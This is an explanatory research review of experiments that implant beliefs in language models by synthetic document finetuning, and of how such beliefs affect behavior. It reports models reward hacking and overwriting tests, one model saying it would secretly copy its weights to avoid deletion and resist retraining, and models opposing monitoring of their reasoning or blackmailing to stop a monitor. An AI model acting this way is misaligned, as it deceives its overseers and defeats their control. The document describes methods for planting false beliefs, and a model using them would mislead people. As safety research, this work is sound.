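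The second part is *robustness*, or whether the belief survives scrutiny. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. The researchers implanted the claim that the amendment had passed by 52 percent to 48. They then told the model it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The model still answered that the amendment had passed. Under the same instruction, a model that had the false account only in its system prompt gave the true result, and so did a model whose weights the researchers had edited directly.

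The third part examines *internal representations* with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. The researchers trained the probe to separate true statements from false ones on ordinary topics, then applied it to true and false answers to questions about the implanted claim. A claim scores well if the probe labels the false answer true and the true answer false. Most claims implanted by SDF scored well, but so did claims that the researchers had only put in the model's prompt. This test therefore can't distinguish a lasting belief from one that the model abandons when first challenged.

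A stricter test looks for any difference between implanted falsehoods and real knowledge. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 facts they had not implanted for comparison. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each fact. The probe identified most of the falsehoods. But it may have picked up on the style of the training documents, which used words such as "surprising" and "unexpected" far more often than normal web pages do, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the model disbelieved the falsehoods.

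### Which claims hold, and which methods work

| Kind of claim | Example | Result after SDF |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of emerging economies, in January 2025 | Held; the stricter probe missed every one |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Held under challenge; the stricter probe missed three of five |
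| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually held under challenge, but the stricter probe caught it |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under scrutiny, and the stricter probe caught it |

The results for events after the cutoff slightly overstate how well the method works, because the original model already found many of those claims plausible. A claim is generally harder to implant if it conflicts with more of what the model knows. Slocum and colleagues could predict this difficulty fairly well before training by giving the original model a multiple-choice question with one true and one false answer, and measuring the probability it assigned to the false one. That probability accounted for close to 60 percent of the variation in success on most of their tests. Asking the model to rate the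 claim's plausibility predicted success much less well.

Egregious claims also need more varied documents. When the researchers used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 for one such claim, with the same amount of training, belief fell from 80 percent to 50 percent. The same reduction did not lower belief in the more plausible claims.

Surprisingly, a model given a persuasive system prompt used the claim in code, advice and rough estimates about as readily as a model trained with SDF, although it gave the claim up much more easily in debate. The researchers had Claude write 20 such prompts for each claim and kept the best one. Editing the weights directly with AlphaEdit did poorly on almost every test. AlphaEdit changes one association at a time, but a detailed story about an election contains many. Splitting the story into single-sentence edits gave the model fragments that it couldn't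 combine, and adding more edits didn't reliably help.

In one experiment, researchers put models in situations where acting on a false claim would cause real harm. A model told to pretend the claim was true did so in most tests, but was much more likely to return to the truth when harm was at stake. On subtle falsehoods and events before the cutoff, the model trained with synthetic document finetuning (SDF) stuck to the false claim far more often. This is good evidence that the SDF model wasn't just pretending, and a reason to worry about false beliefs that models acquire by accident.

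More reasoning didn't stop the models from believing the implanted claims. Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, sometimes considered both the true and the false temperature for baking a cake and then chose the false one. It changed its answer partway through in at most about 10 percent of cases. Across several model families with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), belief in the implanted claims stayed level or grew with size. But the longest reasoning in these tests was about 1,200 tokens, which is very short by current standards, and nobody had trained these models to question their own knowledge.

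### Why a model may know a claim and not use it

Other researchers have had less success changing what models do. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The training changed the models' answers to direct questions but not their behavior on practical tasks. Training on conversations in which an assistant expressed liberal or conservative opinions did change behavior on a practical task, a test of gender bias.

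The tasks probably differed in kind from those of Slocum and colleagues, which would explain why the results appear to conflict. Code for an oven needs a temperature, so a model with a false belief about the temperature will write the wrong number into the program. A fact about factory farms changes a shopping list only if the model also cares about the animals and thinks the shopper would want it to act on that concern. If this is right, technical facts should change behavior more reliably than facts that matter only through a moral judgment. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of fact directly.

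The model also has to recall the fact when it is relevant. Højmark and Scheurer found that recall improved when they left out the marker and the ordinary web pages, which Slocum and colleagues had added to stop models from mentioning the claim too often. Højmark and colleagues also left these out when they implanted beliefs about graders. Writing documents about situations close to the task helped too. A general article saying that European regulators prefer defensive programming might not affect how a model reworks a TypeScript server, but an article about reworking TypeScript servers might. In several experiments, training on a smaller set of documents three times worked better than training on a larger set once.

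These adjustments have side effects. After SDF, between 2 and 10 percent of gpt-oss-120b's answers could trail off into nonsense, and some of the trained models did worse on standard ability tests. The adjustments also make the implanted fact unusually prominent, so an experiment that uses them is good evidence of what a model does once it recalls the fact, but weaker evidence of how often it would recall it in normal use.

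Even a belief that passes every behavioral test may not work like ordinary knowledge. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) implanted a belief that should have changed what a model learned from later training. The model defended the belief in debate and applied it to related questions, but the later training had nearly the opposite effect from the one they had hoped for. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) did steer later learning when it created a new association, but not when it had to override one the model already had.

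### Documents that call the claim false

Training on false claims can make a model believe them even when the documents clearly say they are false. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) found that belief in the false claims rose from 2.5 percent to 88.6 percent after training on documents that called them false. Training on the documents without the warnings raised it to 92.4 percent.

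Slocum and colleagues had found something similar with two kinds of disclaimer. The first was a sentence at the top of each document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The second added a summary of the false account and identified which parts were wrong. Both reduced belief in egregious claims and had little or no effect on the rest, so a specific correction was hardly better than a general one. Labeling each text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan" didn't work either.

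When the researchers put the same documents into a model's context and asked whether they were trustworthy, the model easily found the disclaimer and recognized the documents as false. During training, it either didn't use this ability or learned the claim anyway. One possible reason follows from the loss formula. A disclaimer at the top of every document soon becomes easy to predict, so the model learns little more from it. But the model also has to predict the hundreds of tokens that follow, which state the claim in a new way each time.

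One instruction, to pretend that the false claims were true, did prevent the model from believing them. The researchers trained a model on conversations with a system prompt that listed the claims, labeled them as false, and included this instruction. Once they removed the prompt, the model answered truthfully. They suspect that the model learned to play a role without changing its ordinary beliefs. The instruction was less effective in documents, where it prevented belief in egregious claims but only weakened belief in the others.

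Teaching a model to assert something it doesn't believe may be risky in another way. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) invented a false outcome for each of 12 recent news events. For one set of training data, they instructed a model to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. For another, they described a world in which the outcome was true, along with its consequences. They then trained copies of Qwen3.6-27B on each set and asked the copies unrelated questions designed to reveal harmful or deceptive tendencies.

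For 11 of the 12 events, the copy trained on the coherent world gave fewer bad answers than the copy trained on instructed assertions. Among the latter copies, the more strongly a copy still represented the true outcome, the more bad answers it gave, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.77 on two sets of questions. Screening the data with a safety classifier wouldn't have helped, because it flagged at most 2.2 percent of any of these datasets.

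Pretending was harmless in the earlier experiment, and this result may differ because the training data did not include the instruction to pretend. Slocum and colleagues kept that instruction in the data, so their model could learn to pretend only when told to. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues removed it before training, so their model had to learn to say false things with no sign that it was playing a part. This explanation fits both results, but neither group tested it.

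These findings matter to anyone who fine-tunes a model on news, debunkings or incident reports. A news archive may contain retracted stories with a correction at the top. A fact-check may describe a rumor for ten paragraphs and dismiss it in one, and an incident report may explain at length what the operators wrongly believed. It would be safer to rewrite such material so that it mostly states what is true, and to ask the model about the false claims after training. Another option is to leave the documents out of training and let the system retrieve them as needed, since models do respond to a warning in their context. It is uncertain how far the problem extends to real debunkings, because Slocum and colleagues attached their disclaimers to documents that otherwise supported the claim. An article that argues against a myth throughout gives the model very different text to predict.

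### How a new belief affects its neighbors

A consistent reasoner who adopts a false belief about one thing should also change its opinions about other things. Models that learned the inverse cube law, for example, also changed their estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Experiments with two small Llama 3 models, with 3 billion (3B) and 8 billion (8B) parameters, measured this spread more systematically. They used three sets of SDF documents. One gave bad advice about baking cakes, such as using frozen butter in the batter, another announced a dwarf planet discovered in 2024, and the third said that the answers to sums depend on where you are.

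Each claim had 20 related statements that should be more likely if the claim is true and 20 that should be less likely. For example, if astronomers have found a new dwarf planet, schools are more likely to have updated their science lessons. A linear probe estimated how strongly the model represented each statement as true, from 0 to 1, before and after training.

| Claim and model | The claim itself | Statements that should rise | Statements that should fall |
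|---|---|---|---|
| Cake baking, 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| Cake baking, 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet, 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| Dwarf planet, 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Location-dependent sums, 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| Location-dependent sums, 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

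In the 3B model, belief in the statements that should have become more credible rose for all three claims. In the 8B model, it clearly did so only for the claim about sums, even though belief in the claim itself rose every time. The 3B model's beliefs about unrelated matters also shifted, while the 8B model's mostly did not. The wider spread in the 3B model may therefore partly reflect less precise learning rather than better reasoning about consequences.

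The probe measures belief only roughly here. It gave the dwarf planet claim a score of 0.94 in the 3B model before any training, so the score had almost no room to rise. Two models are too few to establish a trend with size, and both are far smaller than the models most people use.

After training on false documents, the probe also separated true statements from false ones less sharply in general. In the 8B model, the gap between the probe's average scores for plainly true and plainly false statements fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations barely changed the gap, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so a change of subject matter may account for much of the effect.

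Sutradhar and Roger found a clearer side effect, in which models confused real and fictional things, mainly by treating invented things as real. Training on 10,000 documents about one false fact raised the average probability that Qwen3-8B gave to invented minerals, rivers and companies being real from less than 1 percent to 34 percent. Its confidence in real things barely changed. The increase is perhaps to be expected, because the documents confidently described something that doesn't exist.

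### Holding a fact in the prompt or in the weights

SDF needs a new training run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid this with prompt-conditioned SDF, which trains one model to believe whatever appears in a labeled field of its prompt. Each training example has a false fact in the field, followed by a document that treats the fact as true, and only the document counts toward the loss. After enough examples, the model's weights encode a general habit of writing as though the field's contents were common knowledge, but the model still gets any new fact from its context.

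The habit carried over to facts the model had never seen. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's rate of belief in these facts was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Beyond the first 100 training facts, each tenfold increase added about 10 percentage points. The test was easier because the unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate after training on 4,000 facts was about 0.6, compared with 0.76 on the researchers' own facts when they counted only answers that didn't cite the prompt.

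These beliefs were weaker under challenge than beliefs from ordinary SDF. In one test, a user told the model twice that reliable sources contradicted it. The model with the new habit still asserted the false fact at the end of 47 percent of conversations, compared with fewer than 1 percent for the original model. Models trained on documents about a single fact did so even more often. They were also more likely to stay consistent with the false fact when a question assumed the true one, such as a question about ferry trips along New York's Atlantic coast for a model that is supposed to think the city is in the Himalayas.

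The difference is clearest for events after the training cutoff. These are among the easiest claims to put into a model's weights, because nothing there contradicts them, but they were among the hardest for prompt-conditioned SDF. Sutradhar and Roger's explanation is that the model has no memory of such events and so attributes the fact to the prompt. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, mostly followed the field while recognizing the prompt as the source. Its rate of belief reached about 0.9, but stayed at or below 0.2 when the researchers excluded answers that mentioned the prompt.

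When a claim is in the context, its source is visible, so the model can cite the source, discount it, or set it aside and fall back on what it learned in training. A claim in the weights usually has no source attached, so the model can't easily trace it to a suspect document. SDF also teaches the model the documents' supporting details, which it can use to defend the claim. When an opponent argued that the Kansas vote was too close to have had such a large legal effect, the trained model replied with an account of rural turnout and pending court cases, all from the invented story.

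The separation between the two isn't perfect. When Sutradhar and Roger trained at higher learning rates, which change the weights more at each step, the model began to believe the facts even when the field was absent. Context can also weaken a trained belief. When Slocum and colleagues gave their SDF models a web search result containing the true account, belief in the false claim fell substantially, much more than when an opponent pointed out contradictions. The original model was just as easily swayed by a search result containing the false account, so the effect didn't depend on the result being true. A search result changes only the context, so a model that accepts the correction in one conversation will probably repeat the false claim in the next.

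## Which facts about AI change how a model behaves?

A claim about AI systems could affect a model's behavior in almost any conversation because the model may apply the claim to itself, whereas a false oven temperature matters only when someone asks about baking. OpenAI's o3 checkpoints kept or broke promises depending on what they believed about their grader. Beliefs about how AI systems usually behave, whether they are conscious, and what people owe them could have equally wide effects.

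A claim about AI could change a model's behavior in two ways. In *inference*, the model treats the claim as a premise and works out what to do. For example, if it learns that its grader never checks the footnotes, it may conclude that it doesn't need to write them carefully. In *imitation*, the model treats the claim as a description of the character it is supposed to be, and behaves as that character would. If imitation is the main cause, developers should worry about stories of badly behaved AI, even far-fetched ones. If inference is the main cause, they also have to worry about true and useful facts, which they can't simply remove from the training data.

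### Documents about reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rewriting a program's tests instead of fixing the program. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Anthropic, 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether training a model on documents about this behavior makes the model more likely to do it. They generated one set of documents in which Claude always hacks when it gets the chance, and another in which it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no examples for a model to copy. Both sets used reward-hacking vocabulary about equally often, so any difference between the resulting models most likely comes from the claims about Claude's behavior.

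The researchers trained pretrained models of several sizes on each set, then gave them tasks that encouraged cutting corners. One task asked for a highly persuasive review of a phone, and a second model judged whether the review exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported problems. The table shows how often the two most capable models cut corners.

| Model | Before the documents | After reading that Claude hacks | After reading that Claude never hacks |
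|---|---|---|---|
| XL, the largest in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The effect is modest but fairly consistent, with two exceptions among the other models. The second-largest didn't hack more after reading that Claude hacks, and the researchers don't know why. The smallest didn't hack less after reading that Claude never does, perhaps because it often failed to stay on task. Some criteria, such as whether a description of a painting was pretentious, were vague enough that an innocent answer could count as a hack.

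The models' written reasoning changed more than their behavior. The XL model reasoned about maximizing its reward in 0.5 percent of answers before training, 7.3 percent after training on documents in which Claude hacks, and 2.2 percent after training on documents in which Claude never hacks. Hu and colleagues trace the second increase to documents in which the best way to maximize reward is to do what the user wants. That copy of the model reasoned about reward more and hacked less. This looks more like inference than imitation, because the documents described a Claude that puts the user's intent above everything else.

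#### What survived later training

Pretrained models go through post-training, the later stages that turn them into assistants. When Haiku received only light post-training that rewarded correct formatting, the documents about a hacking Claude also made it more deceptive and more likely to match its answers to a user's politics. It tried to overwrite the tests for a Python program in 0.09 percent of cases, compared with 0.02 percent for the model trained on neither set of documents, and it was the only version that ever succeeded.

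More realistic post-training removed most of this behavior. Attempts to overwrite tests fell to about zero, and the extra deception disappeared in all but one variant, where deceptive reasoning rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percent. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained after every method, though some may be noise. The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately, and they expect that using both in sequence would remove more.

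The documents could still affect what a model learned next, however. In another experiment, fine-tuning made reasoning about reward rare in every copy. The researchers then trained the copies on tasks whose grader accepted both hacks and honest solutions. All the copies began to hack more, but those given documents in which Claude hacked reasoned about reward far more often than the rest. An auditor who tested the copies just before this training would have found little difference among them.

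These results come from an artificial setup in which the models were trained on about 90 to 150 million tokens on one subject at the end of pretraining. This made the claims unusually prominent and reduced the models' general ability. In ordinary pretraining data, such claims would be scattered among text on other subjects.

### Stories about good and bad AI

The internet contains plenty of fiction and research about AI systems that deceive people and seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models learn to behave this way because they read that AI does. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI faces a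 high-stakes choice and takes either the misaligned or the aligned action.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions in 4,174 scenarios. In one, the model is designing its successor and can give the successor the developers' goals or its own. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios, which were based on articles. The researchers based the remaining 1,503 on textbooks and wrote no documents for them.

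| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good stories had a large effect, which carried over to situations they didn't cover. The evidence that bad stories do harm is much weaker. Random choices would be misaligned half the time, so a rise from 45 to 51 percent may only mean that the model's choices became more random. On the textbook questions, there was no rise. Tice and colleagues suggest that adding good stories worked better than removing bad ones because the good stories often showed an AI considering the harmful option and explaining why it was wrong. A model trained without any examples of such a choice would not have learned those reasons.

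Good stories still helped after all four models went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories made the misaligned choice 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Even the model trained on bad stories throughout pretraining did better than the ordinary one. The researchers think early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to suppress in later training. When they added the bad stories only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm lasted.

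OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 stories of aligned AI, another on the same number of stories of misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason through reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, with no safety training. On the multiple-choice questions, the copy trained on aligned stories was the most aligned and the copy trained on misaligned stories the least, as expected, but the gaps were smaller and tended to narrow during the reasoning training.

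In realistic conversations, the two kinds of story had similar effects. Both copies did at least as well as the copy given neither, and on a benchmark of concern for human well-being, the copy given stories about misaligned AI did better than the one given stories about aligned AI. On agentic tasks, the three copies did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI tentatively suggests that any text about alignment makes the subject more prominent to the model, whether the AI in the text is aligned or misaligned.

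That explanation would also explain part of the improvement in the smaller models, though not the gap between those trained on good stories and those trained on bad ones. Without the third copy, a researcher who saw good behavior after training on aligned stories would probably have attributed it to the stories' content. The stronger model may have needed more than 340 million tokens of stories, but for now there is little evidence that such stories change what a capable model does at work.

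### Models that claim to be conscious

Claims about the nature of AI systems can also change a model's preferences. GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious. In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model on 600 short examples in which the assistant says it is conscious and has feelings, but is still an AI. They then tested 20 preferences that the examples never mentioned.

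The fine-tuned model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It also expressed opposition to people monitoring its reasoning, a desire for more autonomy and a memory that lasted between conversations, and the view that AI systems deserve moral consideration. Fine-tuning did not clearly change its attitude to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, or its interest in having a body.

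The researchers also trained control copies of GPT-4.1. One learned to say that it was not conscious, and another that it was running on a toaster. The toaster copy behaved much like the original, so teaching a model to say odd things about itself isn't enough to produce the new preferences. A copy that claimed to be a conscious human behaved somewhat differently from the one that claimed to be a conscious AI, which counts against the idea that the training just made the model more human.

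The changes were milder on practical tasks. When a simulated user invited the model to contribute to a proposal for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added clauses to limit the monitoring. It did so openly, and it acted on its new preferences only when the researchers prompted it to. It still helped with tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences, and the researchers never saw it sabotage one. Most of their tests measured the model's stated preferences, which are a poor guide to what it would do in a long task with real tools.

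The effects were weaker in two open-weight models, Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. One reader of *Consciousness Cluster* pointed out that DeepSeek showed almost no change in most of the multi-turn tests about safety research. The reader also criticized the error bars, which were based on only six observations and ignored the randomness of the test, and suspected that the training answers had a large effect because they didn't sound like GPT-4.1. One of the researchers checked this by training on answers in the model's own style. The effect became stronger, possibly because those answers were longer and said more about consciousness.

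It is unclear whether the fine-tuned model believes it is conscious. A system prompt telling the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious shifted its preferences in generally the same directions as fine-tuning did, and much further, so fine-tuning may have taught the model to play a role. However, Claude Opus 4.0 and 4.1, which say they are unsure whether they are conscious, had several of the same preferences without any special prompt or fine-tuning.

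Leaving shutdown and monitoring out of the 600 examples was important. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) rewarded five small models for humanlike answers both about their feelings and about death and the wish to continue existing, so their experiment can't show whether one leads to the other. As a control, they compared each model with a copy rewarded for the opposite answers rather than with the untrained original, because extra training of any kind tends to lower a model's test scores. The models rewarded for humanlike answers resisted leading questions better than the controls but did worse on a test of truthfulness.

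### A model that learned AIs are moral persons

In another 2026 experiment, a researcher used synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to teach Qwen3-32B that some AI systems are moral persons. If an AI is a moral person, its interests count in their own right, and others have duties toward it. The training documents described a fictional 2027 report in which the respected Machine Cognition Consortium assesses 14 advanced AI agents and finds that 11 are moral persons. Training made three passes through 6,903 documents of about 1,000 tokens each.

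The tests of belief depth compared the implanted claim with a story in which the same consortium decides that AI systems are not moral persons, because nobody knows what a real report in 2027 would conclude. The trained model scored highly, and so did the original model when its prompt included the implanted story.

The researcher then asked 50 questions about an imaginary scandal in 2028, in which an AI has taken money from its user's bitcoin wallet and says it deserves the money for the degrading, unpaid work of writing clickbait. The original model almost never sided with the AI. The trained model sympathized more with the AI than with the human in 38 percent of its answers, and the original model did so considerably more often when it had the story in its prompt.

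Prompting may have worked better because the trained model needed a reminder of the documents, and most of the questions didn't mention the year or use "long-horizon", the documents' term for the agents in the report. In a separate chat, a user asked whether it was all right to delete an annoying language model, and the trained model saw no problem. When the user added that it was a long-horizon agent, the trained model's reasoning mentioned the consortium and compared deletion to ending a person's life.

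#### The interview and the workplace

The researcher also had another AI model audit the original and trained models in conversations of up to 30 turns, and a third model scored the results. The two models differed sharply in an interview about AI welfare. The trained model called itself a moral person, although the fictional report gave that status only to 11 other systems. In one conversation, it said it would secretly copy its weights to another server to avoid deletion and would resist training meant to remove that tendency. But it said it would not disable its own shutdown, because that would subvert the operator's control.

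The judge gave the model a poor score in the interview partly for fabrication, which was unrelated to these views. The auditor knew that the consortium didn't exist and challenged the model about it, and the model kept changing its answer about whether it had made the consortium up. This is a general problem with implanting false facts, because an auditor who doesn't share the belief will treat the model's ordinary recall as lying.

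In five of the other six scenarios, the trained model behaved much like the original. These included an order to delete an AI that said it wanted to keep existing, a chance to make unauthorized payments to an AI that complained about its work, and a choice between helping a human and helping an AI with equal needs. In the sixth, the model found evidence that researchers might be mistreating AI systems. It scored badly, but mostly because it invented the results of actions it never took.

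Each scenario had only five conversations, and some with the original model failed, so the comparison was often between five conversations and four. One strange conversation could change an average a good deal, and the audit could easily have missed a modest effect in the workplace scenarios. The researcher also ran out of money before auditing the prompted model, which had shown the larger change on the 50 questions. The contrast between the interview and the workplace is still plausible, because the interview raised AI welfare directly, while the other scenarios mostly left the model to make the connection.

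A model that starts to weigh an AI's interests as heavily as a person's may have kept its values and changed its beliefs about who counts as a moral person. If so, it would give the same answer before and after training when asked whether moral persons deserve protection. An auditor who discovered the new weighting in an interview would have good reason for alarm, but couldn't establish from the interview whether the model's values or its beliefs had changed.

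### Inference or imitation?

Most of these experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations, because their documents supported both. Hu and colleagues' documents claimed that Claude always hacks, which a model could imitate. They also claimed that Anthropic's training tasks are easy to exploit and that hacking is the most efficient way to earn reward, and a model could infer from this that it should hack. A better design, which none of these experiments used, would vary these two kinds of claims independently. One set of documents would describe exploitable tasks and a Claude that never exploits them, and another would describe secure tasks and a Claude that always tries to exploit them.

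The personhood experiment has a similar problem. Its fictional report described AI agents that adopted projects nobody had given them, and the trained model seemed to repeat this in the interview when it claimed to have goals that came from no prompt or reward. But the summary used to generate the documents didn't mention secret copying, so the model must have either inferred that idea from its new status or borrowed it from other stories about AI.

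One way to test whether a model inferred its new behavior from a claim is to ask a model not trained on the claim what would follow from it. A reader of Chua and colleagues had the original GPT-4.1 rate how good or bad various ways of treating a "conscious AI" would be. It gave −4 to deleting the AI's weights, +5 to granting it moral consideration and 0 to red-teaming it. The ratings correlated at 0.77 with the preferences of the model trained to claim consciousness. The reader concluded that GPT-4.1 already had these moral views and applied them to itself once it took itself to be conscious.

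The result is persuasive within the limits of a quick test with one prompt and one answer. It explains why red-teaming was an exception, which a general tendency to complain would not. But it doesn't rule out imitation, because GPT-4.1 may have learned both its moral views and its picture of a conscious AI from the same books and films.

Changing the model's name more cleanly separates imitation of a persona from the goal of being accurate and helpful. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training on about 20,000 documents that attribute a false belief to Qwen3 and make clear that it is false. A model with only the goal of being accurate and helpful should still answer correctly. A model that imitates Qwen3 should repeat the mistake when its system prompt identifies it as Qwen3, but answer correctly when the prompt identifies it as Claude.

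Training Qwen3-32B on documents that said Qwen3 held a harmless false belief, such as an error about which substances an enzyme needs, made it repeat the falsehood more often under its own name. It did so most often when the prompt told it to play the part of Qwen3. It adopted dangerous errors, such as the claim that a toxic nickel compound forms only at industrial temperatures, much less. The model took more than 3,000 training steps to adopt one harmless error when it reasoned before answering, compared with about 500 when it didn't. When the researchers put the documents in the context instead of training on them, the model accepted that Qwen3 held the false belief but didn't repeat the falsehood itself.

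The results varied. The model hardly adopted one harmless error about hemoglobin, and it repeated the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from space as often under the name Claude as under the name Qwen3. The prompt "you are Qwen3" may also work as an instruction to act like Qwen3, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers propose training the identity into the model so they can test it without a prompt. They had thought much more imitation was plausible, and they consider the result negative overall.

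They also repeated the reward-hacking experiment with documents about Qwen3. Under its own name, the model flattered users' political views more if it had read that Qwen3 hacks more than other models, and less if it had read that Qwen3 hacks less. Under the name Claude, the two sets of documents made little difference. This suggests that some of Hu and colleagues' effect was imitation. But the difference also nearly vanished when the model had no system prompt or a long one describing it as Qwen3. Imitation should have produced a difference with the long prompt.

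Both processes therefore seem likely to occur. Imitation is easiest to see in quick answers where nothing is at stake, and it weakens when copying the described AI would hurt someone. Inference better explains GPT-4.1's new preferences. Højmark and colleagues also reduced the scope for imitation by leaving AI models' responses out of their documents about graders. Their results are stronger evidence of inference than any from the experiments on reward-hacking documents.

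### When a model voices a view but learns the opposite lesson

Models that learn to reward hack sometimes become worse in unrelated ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. They may deceive users or help with harmful requests, although nobody trained them to. One remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to hack, but it is less likely to learn that it is the kind of AI that does bad things. Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could provide the same protection in advance, which would help when a developer can't control the later training.

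Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws in their tests. The model adopted this view, describing hacking favorably, defending the view when challenged, and approving of its own hacked solutions more than the original model did. The researchers then trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, rewarding it for passing them, which it could do only by cheating. For comparison, they trained the original model on the same problems with and without an inoculation prompt.

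Each model's misalignment score was the average of ten scores. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor, and the other two came from scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system or frame a colleague. The four runs that began with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs that began with the original model and used no inoculation prompt. With the prompt, models that hacked scored about the same as models that never learned to hack.

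The documents caused some of the harm before any hacking took place. They raised the score on the blackmail scenario from about 0 to about 0.9, and the researchers aren't sure why. Excluding that scenario, the two models had similar scores before they learned to hack, and learning to hack still did more damage to the one given the documents.

| Starting model, without the blackmail scenario | Before learning to hack | After learning to hack | Increase |
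|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Llama trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

When the researchers fixed the flaws in the coding tasks so that cheating no longer worked, the model that had read the documents reached only 0.334. Most of its increase therefore came from learning to hack rather than from extra training in general.

Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misbehavior that the model already had from pretraining, even while teaching it to speak well of hacking. They also tried to create a new link, using about 19,000 other documents claiming that AI systems that hack tend to judge actions by their consequences. Neither these documents nor training to hack made much difference alone, but a model that received both judged actions by their consequences noticeably more often when answering ethical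 questions.

These results come from one model and one set of coding problems. Two hundred million tokens is also little compared with pretraining, so a larger or more specific set of documents might have worked. Similar methods can have the intended effect. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about the principles they were supposed to follow. Models trained on different principles could then develop different values from identical fine-tuning. A developer who wants to know how a model will respond to further training therefore has to run that training on a copy and test the result, because the model's stated beliefs may be misleading.

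## What do reading, searching and long conversations do to a model that is not retrained?

A model computes each next token from all the text in its context, so new text can change its behavior while the weights stay the same. If *x* is a question and *c* is the text that has built up since the session began, the model's answer *y* follows *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*) instead of *P*(*y* | *x*). The same is true of actions, because an agent acts by writing tool calls, such as a command to search the web or pay an invoice. The software around the model carries out the command and adds the result to the context, where it can influence every later choice, as can the agent's own earlier answers.

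An agent can act on a document that is no longer in its context, because persistent memory carries notes into later sessions and many systems replace the older parts of a long session with a summary. Attackers can exploit this by planting documents, but ordinary work can also change what a model does.

### Before and after a book or an argument

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, had them do one of four activities, and then asked the question again. In a debate, two models from different families argued opposite sides. In persuasion, one model spent ten rounds trying to persuade another with an assigned technique, such as supplying facts or evoking empathy. In reading, a model summarized up to 80,000 words of a political work, such as Roger Scruton's *Conservatism* or Karl Marx's *Capital*. In research,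 an agent searched the web for material about the same works and wrote a report.

The researchers measured stated belief by having the model choose between two statements, such as one supporting stricter gun laws and one opposing them. Many of these statements are opinions rather than factual claims, so "belief" has a broader meaning here than elsewhere in this research. To measure behavior, they had the model make a decision that implied support for one side or the other. In one task, the model works at a border checkpoint and uses a tool to approve or deny an applicant whose documents are missing. A second model, GPT-5-mini, classified what each choice implied and counted a denial as support for stricter immigration controls. This reading is debatable, since an official with no political views might also deny entry to someone without papers.

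The table shows the percentage of answers that changed, with stated belief first and behavior second.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
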